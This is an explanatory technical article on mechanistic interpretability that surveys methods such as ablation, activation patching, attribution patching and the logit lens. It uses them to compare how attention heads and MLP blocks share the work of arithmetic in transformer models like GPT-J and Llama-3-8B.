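# Locating computation in the MLP and attention parts of transformers, and using it to prune, edit and tune models

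## Attention, MLPs and how researchers measure what each one does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The other part, a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers who have traced particular abilities through trained models have found, roughly, that the models seem to do arithmetic mainly in their MLPs, while translation depends heavily on attention.

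If the contrast holds, it has practical uses. An engineer who needs a small model for sums could delete the parts that sums do not use (pruning). Someone who wants to correct a fact or remove an ability could change only a few weights (model editing). Further training (fine-tuning) could update only the parts that matter for the skill in question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, collected over 200 papers on this kind of work, including methods that update as little as 0.1% of a model's neurons. They concede that many interventions rely on a single method to locate the relevant parts, with no guarantee that it finds the right ones.

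*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field behind these methods, as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field's tools do not all measure the same thing, so some of the apparent evidence about attention and MLPs depends on which tool a researcher used.

### One layer of a transformer

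At every position in the text the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers whose length $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a stored representation of the token, and every attention head and MLP block takes it as input and adds something to it. With $x$ for the residual stream at all positions (one row per position), and leaving out normalisation steps, a layer does this:

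$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. Because components only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of their outputs and the original token vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers on this fact, which lets researchers ask what a single component contributes.

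Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. One head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x) = A\,x\,W_V W_O$$

The matrix $A$ holds the head's attention weights. The row for each position shows how much the head draws on that position and each earlier one, and its entries add up to 1. The product $W_V W_O$ determines what information the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, since $A$ mixes positions while $W_V W_O$ acts on each vector by itself.

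The MLP block is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sigma(x\,W_{\text{up}})\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each MLP neuron pairs one column of $W_{\text{up}}$, the input pattern that activates the neuron, with one row of $W_{\text{down}}$, the vector that the neuron adds when active. Nothing in this formula combines one row of $x$ with another. The block does the same operation at every position and has no access to the neighbours.

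The architecture therefore imposes some division of labour between attention and MLPs. Given the prompt "17 + 25 =", the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign, but the MLP blocks there can't help compute the sum until attention heads have brought in information about the two numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the current one. Adding MLP blocks to such a model would not help, since they too would receive only the current token. Deleting all the attention from a model would ruin its arithmetic, its translation and almost everything else that depends on context.

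It is almost trivial that a task needs attention, but harder to tell whether the heads only deliver the inputs of a calculation or also do part of it. The equations allow both. For a fixed attention pattern $A$, a head is linear and outputs a weighted mixture of transformed vectors, and a mixture of "17" and "25" is not yet "42". But $A$ itself depends nonlinearly on the text, which lets a head make comparisons and choices, such as finding the earlier word that matches the current one. An MLP block can also simply pass information along.

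*Assign and Add* (2026) gives a clear example of attention heads bringing inputs together and an MLP block computing the answer from them. The model is a small transformer whose task includes modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). The vector that reached the second layer's MLP block was close to the sum of what that layer's heads carry for each of the two numbers. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity off a model's internal vectors, could predict the model's output from the vectors after that MLP block but not from the vectors before it.

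That result comes from one small model trained for the purpose. Work on general language models often assumes the same order of events. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for example, searches for addition neurons only in MLP layers that come after the numbers have arrived. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, but it cannot show that attention does no arithmetic, because it only examines MLPs.

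### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation is the bluntest test. A researcher runs the model on a task with a component's output removed and records how much worse the model does. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that zero has no special meaning inside a network. A block may add a large constant to the stream on every prompt, and later layers come to rely on it, so deleting it causes damage unrelated to the task. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score other models' answers, includes the same warning. Mean ablation is somewhat gentler because it replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes what varies.

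Either way, the researcher loses everything the component did. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A component could matter here because the text is in English, because the sentence states a fact about a place, or because the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation does not separate these. Activation patching does, through the choice of a second prompt:

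1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance "17 + 25 =" (the clean prompt) and "17 + 35 =" (the corrupted one).
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's answer has moved, and repeat for the other components.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the effect of a component $n$ as

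$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L\big(M(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x'))\big) - L\big(M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the original prompt, $x'$ the prompt that supplies the replacement, and $L$ a measure of the output. The average runs over many pairs of prompts. Ablation fits the same formula, with zeros or a mean in place of $n(x')$. For $L$, Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Because components add to the logits, this measure gives each component partial credit roughly in proportion to its contribution. It also ignores components that raise both logits equally.

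To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the logit of 42 is 6 higher than the logit of 52 on "17 + 25 =". On "17 + 35 =" it is 5 lower, so $L$ is −5 and the gap between the two prompts is 11.

| Component patched (invented) | $L$ after patching | Effect $c(n)$ | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that brings in the second number | −4.0 | −10.0 | 0.91 |
| A later MLP block | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.41 |
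| An unrelated head | 5.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The shares in the table add up to more than 1 because the head comes before the MLP block and part of the head's effect passes through it. Researchers therefore cannot sum such effects and conclude that MLPs account for 31% of the computation. After the MLP patch, the model's output still favors 42, so a researcher who counted only right and wrong answers would have recorded no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work for this reason.

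### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components are necessary, because the behaviour breaks without their proper output. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If an output needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either component is enough, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the output.

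Trained models often carry out a function in duplicate. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little until someone disables the main head and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost. Removing components one at a time therefore understates their contribution to such functions.

In their made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where an MLP neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since its clean output already contains the result of everything before it. Denoising doesn't show where the calculation takes place, because any component late enough in the chain passes the test, including a head that only carries a finished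 answer to the last position. Showing that a component transforms its inputs rather than just delivering them requires comparing the information present before and after it, as *Assign and Add* did with probes.

Researchers usually apply these ideas to a whole set of components, a circuit, which they hold causally responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure the necessity of a set $S$ against a control:

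$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The control is a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. It is needed because removing any large part of a model does some harm. If a model gets 90% of sums right when intact, 80% with the control removed and 40% with $S$ removed (invented figures again), the necessity of $S$ is 0.44.

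For sufficiency, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, use a score called faithfulness. They run the model on a clean prompt, replace every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and compute

$$F = \frac{L(\text{circuit}) - L(\text{corrupted})}{L(\text{clean}) - L(\text{corrupted})}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt. In the invented example, a circuit that brought $L$ back to 3.8 would score 8.8/11, or 0.8.

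A circuit that is sufficient by this test can still fail completely when an engineer prunes everything else. During the test, the rest of the model is still running, but on a slightly different prompt, so it supplies whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next.

Specificity is the degree to which removing a circuit, or set of components, damages its own task more than other tasks. A circuit can be necessary for addition merely because it is necessary for every task. Li and Subramani measure a version of specificity by holding the task fixed and changing the circuit. They take the drop in accuracy when they remove the task's own circuit, and subtract the average drop on the same task when they remove other tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition falls 50 points without the addition circuit and an average of 45 points without the others, the difference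 is only 5 points, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition. Holding the task fixed avoids mistaking a task's fragility for specificity. If they instead removed one circuit and compared the damage across tasks, a fragile task would lose more accuracy than the others whichever circuit they removed.

### Paths, gradients and the logit lens

Path patching confines a change to a single route through the model, whereas an ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it. The researcher alters the output of one component, passes the altered version to only one chosen receiver, and freezes the other components at their original values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gave a general form of the method and connected it to the path-specific effect, an existing idea in causal statistics. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used path patching to trace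 the behaviour of one late attention head back to four earlier ones. Inspection showed that these were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

The score measures direct communication between two heads only if the other components are frozen. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that lets them change, so its score covers every route from one head to the other, including those through other components. The paper states explicitly that this does not establish direct communication. This is a major limitation for locating computation, because an MLP block on the route could perform the computation even though both ends of the measured link are attention heads.

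All these interventions are slow, since each component needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from gradients, which give the slope of the output measure with respect to each activation:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right]$$

Attribution patching estimates every component's effect on the output using two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that the output changes linearly as an activation moves from its value in one forward run to its value in the other, which is often untrue. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported a fairly weak match between estimated and true effects ($R^2$ = 0.27).

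This error matters because it can differ between attention and MLPs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates with true patching effects in eight models. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence where two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. The figures below are correlations with the true effects. The last column is for RelP, their method, which replaces the raw gradient with a more stable quantity that also comes from a backward pass.

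| Model | Attention outputs, gradient estimate | MLP outputs, gradient estimate | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

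In GPT-2 small, the gradient estimate is nearly perfect for attention but nearly useless for MLPs, so a study that ranked both by this score would be comparing well-measured heads with badly measured MLP blocks. The gap almost disappears in Gemma2-2B and reverses in Qwen2-7B, where both estimates are poor, so there is no standard correction. Researchers also can't tell in advance which models the estimate will be accurate for. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) ran the same check on two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other.

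A popular refinement, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. It helps, but the results still depend on the choice of method. Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with integrated gradients and with RelP, and the scores correlated at only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had less in common than the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

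Pruning tools often use an even cruder measure, the size of the gradient on a component's weights. Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, compared this with mean ablation in four-layer transformers with four heads per layer. The correlation between the two was 0.73 on a task of reversing a sequence and 0.32 on sorting one. In one trained copy of the sorting model, removing two low-gradient components cut accuracy on longer sequences from 65% to 33%, while removing two high-gradient ones raised it to 68.5%. In another copy, removing high-gradient components cut accuracy on ordinary sequences from 91% to 52%. The models are tiny and these accuracy figures come from single training runs, but they show that a component with a small gradient can be essential, so pruning on gradient size alone is risky.

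The logit lens needs no second prompt and no intervention. It takes a vector from inside the model, such as the output of one MLP block, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final vector:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z\,W_U)$$

The result is a list of the tokens that $z$ would make most likely if the model stopped there. The lens shows only a component's direct effect on the output, so a component that prepares an intermediate result for later layers may look like noise. If the output of a late MLP block puts "42" at the top after "17 + 25 =", the block may have computed the sum, or it may be repeating an answer already present in the stream. Barez and colleagues make the general point, about probes, that finding information in a network does not by itself show what the network does with it.

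### What to count

Even if all the methods agreed, a statement such as "40% of the arithmetic circuit is MLP" would depend on what counts as one unit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, follows the usual convention of treating each attention head and each entire MLP block as one node, although the two differ greatly in size.

An attention head has four weight matrices of size $d \times d_{\text{head}}$. In a model with $d$ = 4,096 and 32 heads of size 128 in each layer, that makes about 2.1 million weights per head. An MLP block typically has two matrices and four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes about 134 million weights in the same model. A single MLP node therefore has as many weights as 64 head nodes, or twice as many as the whole attention layer. Many recent models add a third matrix to the MLP block, which changes these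 figures.

The baseline MLP share also varies between models. Li and Subramani counted 234 nodes in Gemma 2 2B, which has eight attention heads per layer, and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, which has 32. MLP blocks are therefore one node in nine in Gemma and one in 33 in Qwen, so picking nodes at random would give an MLP share of about 11% in Gemma and 3% in Qwen. By parameter count, the MLP share of a standard transformer is about two thirds. A circuit's MLP share is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline for that model and unit of counting. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani report that MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit.

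How compact a circuit looks depends on the units used to measure it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) works with individual MLP neurons, which number in the hundreds of thousands even in models of two to four billion weights. A circuit can then include a small part of an MLP block rather than all or none of it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked at features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network learns to pick out. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Researchers also have no agreed way to convert between a neuron and a slice of an attention head, so a neuron-level study cannot easily report the MLPs' share of a circuit.

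### An arithmetic circuit annotated by hand

Several of these problems appear together in a set of components in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out what the parts of a circuit do. To grade the agents, they annotated by hand the roles of ten components in adding three numbers, A + B + C. They used 99 prompts, all of which the intact model answered correctly, and deliberately included some components that looked important but were not. The table lists seven of the ten, with the model's accuracy after zeroing each one by itself. The logit-lens column shows how often the correct answer was among the five tokens that the component's output favoured most.

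| Component | Role according to Khan and colleagues | Answer in top five of the logit lens | Accuracy with it zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Delivers A | – | 19.2% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Delivers B | – | 37.4% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Delivers C | – | 74.7% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | Backup for C | – | 98.0% |
| Layer 20, MLP block | Builds features for the sum | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| Layer 29, MLP block | Points at the answer, redundant | 39.4% | 100% |
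| Layer 31, MLP block | Points at the answer, redundant | 56.6% | 99.0% |

Removing the MLP block in layer 31 makes the model miss only one prompt in 99, although the logit lens alone would suggest that the model does its addition there. The two results differ partly because the block's output favours numbers in general. It gave the correct answer a mean logit of 15.67, but it also gave 14.5 to 15.1 to the operands and the partial sums, so the answer's advantage was about one logit or less. This explanation fits layer 29 less well, because the output of its MLP block does single out the answer and gives almost nothing to the partial sums. Removing that block still doesn't reduce accuracy, presumably because earlier layers have already determined the answer. When Khan and colleagues patched in the block's output from a prompt with a different number, the logits moved by about 1.3 towards the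 wrong answer but the prediction never changed, so the block has an effect that accuracy doesn't measure. They also removed these blocks one at a time, and this can make two redundant blocks each look dispensable even though the model needs one of them.

The block in layer 20 shows the opposite pattern. The lens reveals almost nothing in its output, neither the answer nor a recognisable partial sum, yet zeroing it causes a 26-point drop. Its output depends about equally on all three numbers. Khan and colleagues say the block builds intermediate features, which fits the evidence, but they do not identify those features.

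Ablating attention heads can be very misleading about where a model does a calculation. Head 21 in layer 16 gives 98% of its attention to the first number. Cutting only that link lowers accuracy to about 10%, while cutting its links to the other two numbers changes nothing, so the head clearly passes along the first number rather than doing the addition. But ablating this head alone has three times the effect of ablating the most important MLP block in the set, so a ranking by ablation would suggest that Llama-3-8B does its addition with attention. Ablation can also understate a head's importance when other heads act as backups. Disabling head 31 in layer 15 seems to lower accuracy by only two points, but when head 3 is also disabled, losing head 31 lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%.

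Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly and was partly right about the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated a strong logit-lens signal as evidence of a cause, a mistake people also make.

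## Intervention studies that trace arithmetic through a model

The heads and MLP blocks that Khan and colleagues annotated in Llama-3-8B fit a general account of how language models do arithmetic, in which attention moves the numbers to the last token of the prompt and MLP blocks at that token compute the answer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) provided early evidence for this account by patching activations in four models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights.

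### One sum in GPT-J

Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They reused six question templates from earlier work for each of the four basic operations. The addition templates included "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and "25 + 7 =". They put two solved examples before each question and used numbers from 1 to 300, because GPT-J's tokenizer splits larger ones into several tokens. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, doing best on multiplication (82.8%) and worst on division (40.8%).

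To follow 25 + 7 through the model, Stolfo and colleagues would pair it with the same question about other numbers, say 40 and 9. They patch the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks, one at a time and at every token, from the first question into a run on the second, and measure how far the probabilities move from 49 towards 32. With $r$ for the first answer (32) and $r'$ for the second (49), the indirect effect of a component $z$ is

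$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right]$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*_z$ the same probability after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch raises the probability of 32 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 49 from 0.60 to 0.40. The indirect effect is then (4 + 0.5)/2, or 2.25. Most of it comes from 32, since even a small gain is a large relative change for an answer that starts near zero.

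Patching had large effects in three places. One was the first MLP block at the tokens for the two numbers, which is unsurprising because those tokens differ. The other two were at the last token, in attention in layers 11 to 18, with a peak at layer 13, and in MLP blocks around layer 20. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the numbers and changed the operation, for example from "sum" to "product", they saw much the same pattern.

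The order suggests that the model first delivers the two numbers and then calculates with them, but the MLP blocks around layer 20 might just be passing the numbers along. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, because the numbers differ, while one that carries only the answer should have almost none, because its output is about the same in both runs.

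Raw effects are hard to compare between the two versions. When both sums have the same answer, that answer already has a high probability, so relative changes are small whatever the component does. (A drop from 0.60 to 0.40 would give an indirect effect of only 0.08.) Stolfo and colleagues also report a share, which avoids this problem. They add up the effects of the MLP blocks at the last token in the second half of the model and divide by the total for all MLP blocks at all tokens:

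$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{late, last token}} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in \text{all MLPs}} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

| Model and task | Late-MLP share, answers differ | Late-MLP share, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two numbers | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, two numbers | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, two numbers | 36.1% | 7.5% |
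| Goat (LLaMA tuned on arithmetic), two numbers | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

In GPT-J, the share falls by about 90% when the answers match. The MLP blocks with the largest effects also change, from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18, which suggests that the earlier blocks are still processing the numbers and the later ones hold the result. Attention has about the same profile across layers in both versions and still peaks at layer 13, as expected if it only delivers the numbers. This comparison is better evidence than the size of any single effect because it distinguishes components that carry the numbers from those that carry the result.

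### Number retrieval and factual recall

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether late MLP blocks in GPT-J matter mainly for arithmetic, or also for other questions with numeric answers or for questions in general. They compared arithmetic with retrieving a number from a text (such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?") and completing facts (such as which country Paris is the capital of). The late-MLP share was 40.2% for arithmetic, 8.7% for retrieval and 4.2% for facts.

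These figures show that MLP effects are distributed differently across the three tasks. For facts, the largest effects are in early MLP blocks at the tokens that name the subject. The model may still need the late blocks for a task where their share is low, but Stolfo and colleagues didn't remove those blocks to see which tasks the model then did worse on. They also didn't compare attention with MLPs directly, since the share counts only MLP effects.

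They ranked the 4,096 coordinates of the layer 19 MLP block's output vector by their effect on each task. (They call these coordinates neurons, but most studies use that word for the hidden units.) The top 400 coordinates for sums in digits and for sums in words overlapped by 50%. The overlap was 22 to 23% between sums and number retrieval, and 9 to 10% between sums and factual recall, which is about what chance would give (9.8%). So arithmetic seems to use this block differently from factual recall, but its overlap with number retrieval, which needs no calculation, is more than twice the chance level. The comparison also ignores how large the effects are.

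### Two layers of transfer in Llama-3-8B

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a whole, so they could not tell which heads deliver the numbers or how many layers the delivery takes. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, answered both questions for Llama-3-8B by cutting communication between tokens until the model could no longer do sums. Their main task was A + B + C with numbers from 0 to 100, which the intact model gets right 99.4% of the time. Counting the model's 32 layers from 0, the reduced version works in three stages:

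1. In layers 0 to 14, no token receives any information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every earlier token. The other tokens can attend only to themselves and to the marker that begins every text.
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last token can also attend only to itself and the marker.

The marker is an exception because models usually put a lot of attention on the first token, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking that attention ruins performance.

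For the first stage they invented a variant of mean ablation. They replace the vector of each token $x_t$ after the waiting layers with

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[\,m(x', t, L_{\text{wait}})\,\big]$$

where $m(x', t, L_{\text{wait}})$ is the vector that the model computes at position $t$ of prompt $x'$ after $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers, here 15. The average runs over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. In "25 + 7 + 40 =", the vector at 7 becomes the average over many sums whose second number is 7. It still reflects what those prompts have in common, including that 7 is the second number in a sum, but it contains nothing about the 25. For the other two stages they edit the attention scores directly, setting the forbidden ones to minus infinity so that their weights come out as zero.

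The reduced model gets the right answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the intact model answers correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues call this figure faithfulness, although it is simpler than the logit-based score of the same name. Performance collapses if the transfer between tokens starts one layer later, and a single layer of transfer isn't enough.

After layer 16 the last token can receive no more information from the other tokens, so the rest of the calculation has to happen at that position, mostly in the MLP blocks. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found what seems to be the same boundary with a different method, copying the last token's vector from one sum into another. Up to layer 16 this never made the model give the first sum's answer, and from layer 17 on it always did. Yan counts layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is apparently layer 16 in *All for One*. Deleting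 all the attention layers beyond the boundary also leaves accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that attention plays no large part in the final calculation.

A reduced model that works might still compute its answers in a way the intact model never does. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore tested the intact model by stopping the last token from attending to the others in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 greatly reduced accuracy on all eight types of sum, and doing it in layer 16 hurt all but two. The results don't match the reduced model perfectly, because layer 13 also mattered for A − B − C, while the reduced model is almost perfect on those sums with layer 13 in its waiting stage. Mamidanna and colleagues don't explain this difference.

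Few of the heads in the two transfer layers matter. Mamidanna and colleagues removed the 64 heads one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. After 59 removals, accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5% in the reduced model and 98.8% in the otherwise intact model. On A + B − C, the reduced model had 95.0% accuracy after 56 removals.

| Next head removed from the reduced model, A + B + C | Accuracy afterwards |
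|---|---|
| (59 heads already removed) | 95.5% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | 93.0% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 64.5% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 8.5% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | 1.5% |
| Layer 16, head 21 | 0.5% |

Three of these heads (21, 13 and 3) each attend to one of the numbers. Khan and colleagues later confirmed that they deliver the numbers, and found that head 31, whose removal has little effect here, is mainly a backup. With the logit lens, Mamidanna and colleagues also found one head in layer 26 and one in layer 28 whose outputs regularly pointed to the correct answer. This is weak evidence that attention does the arithmetic, because both heads attend mostly to the opening marker, and Khan and colleagues found that late components of this kind have little causal effect.

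### What the early layers do in the meantime

These results don't show that an engineer could delete attention from the first 15 layers of a model used as a calculator, because the averages come from running those layers intact on many other sums. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of delaying the exchange of information between tokens, including copying each token's initial vector straight to layer 15 and letting each token attend only to itself and the marker. The model couldn't answer any prompts with any of the four. The early layers seem to do work that is the same for every sum of a given form, such as identifying the prompt as a sum and locating each number in it.

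*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) found that zeroing early attention layers severely damages Llama-3.2-3B's arithmetic. The study zeroed attention one layer at a time on problems such as 2 + 3 × 3. Without attention in the first layer, the model failed 95.7% of the problems it had previously got right. Zeroing the second layer's attention made it fail 42.2%, and zeroing layers after 19 had little effect. This is compatible with the averaging study, because averaging removes only the information about particular numbers, while zeroing also removes the general preparation.

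The reduced model also can't add A and B at the second number's position and send the partial sum onward, because that position never receives A. Its score shows that Llama-3-8B doesn't have to work this way, though it may sometimes do so. Partial results do appear in at least one related model, Llama-3.2-3B. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 4,401 problems that this model solved, and the intermediate value (9 in the example above) ranked first at some layer in 63.6% of them. This always happened directly after an MLP block, which again suggests that MLPs produce the results. They also found that removing attention, even in some middle layers, made these values appear less often, as expected if the MLPs depend on attention for their inputs.

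### Where the reduced model fails

Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the same reduced version of Llama-3-8B on two-number problems with other wordings. The intact model answers at least 89.9% of the prompts correctly in every case, and the figures below are again percentages of those correctly answered prompts.

| Form of the prompt (addition) | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 25+7= | 85.4% | 98.7% |
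| The sum of 25 and 7 is | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum of 25 and 7? Answer: | 100% | 100% |
| If you add 25 to 7, you will get | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| John has 25 cookies. Jane has 7 cookies. Together they have | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A line of Python that adds two variables and prints the result | 0.1% | 2.0% |

So the reduced model handles ordinary English when the prompt names the operation, but it fails almost completely on stories and code. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that interpreting such prompts requires further components, which they do not identify. This interpretation probably happens before the calculation, since *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama-3 models use a common set of late MLP neurons for bare sums, word problems and code. If so, two layers of transfer to the last token are too few to convey which operation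 those neurons should perform.

The reduced version is also weaker on multiplication, keeping 71.0% of the intact model's correct answers in Llama-3-8B and only 50.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. For A − B + C, it keeps 31.2% of correct answers in Llama-3-8B, but the intact model solves fewer than 30% of these problems. Llama-3.1-8B is good at them, and its reduced version keeps 96.7% of its correct answers.

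The transfer also isn't this brief in all transformers. In two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, tokens could wait for at most about 11 layers before performance suffered, transfer took longer, and the boundaries between stages were more gradual. Mamidanna and colleagues chose nine layers of waiting followed by seven or eight of transfer, and these reduced versions kept between 44% and 79% of correct answers.

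### Models that can add and models that cannot

Llama is better at sums than these older models and separates delivery from calculation more cleanly, so the separation might be what makes a model good at arithmetic. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) come close to this view in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, first presented at the MathNLP workshop in 2025. They conclude that attention and MLPs have clearly different functions in a model that is good at arithmetic, that a weak model lacks this division, and that the division appears to be crucial for success.

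The study compared two models on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97% of additions with numbers up to 99 and 79% of those with numbers up to 520. GPT-2 XL solved 8% and 0%, respectively. In both models, the researchers applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token after each attention layer and each MLP block.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, the readings after attention were very different from those after MLP blocks. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, 87% to 99% of the probability was on numbers. The first number in the sum was the top prediction after some attention layer in 49% of prompts and the second in 45%, but neither was the top prediction after any MLP block. The plus sign appeared after attention in layer 37. For the larger sums, the correct answer began to appear after MLP blocks around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction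 only in the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, the readings after attention and after MLP blocks were similar, and the numbers from the prompt appeared in both.

This comparison can't show that the division causes the skill. GPT-NeoX-20B is more than ten times as large as GPT-2 XL, and the two models had different training data. GPT-2 XL also solves almost none of the sums, so its lack of a visible division could be a result of that failure rather than the cause. The readings are also only observations. Baeumel and colleagues did intervene by swapping attention outputs between prompts. When the prompts differed in the operator, swaps in layer 14 lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. But they report these swaps only for GPT-NeoX-20B, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the later MLP blocks rely on the attention outputs.

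The logit lens may also miss much of the delivery. In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers appeared as a top prediction, even though the model needs both. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model treats the visible number as an argument and gradually transforms the hidden one into the result. A simpler explanation is that the second number is present in a form the lens can't detect. At least in Llama-3-8B, separate heads deliver all three numbers.

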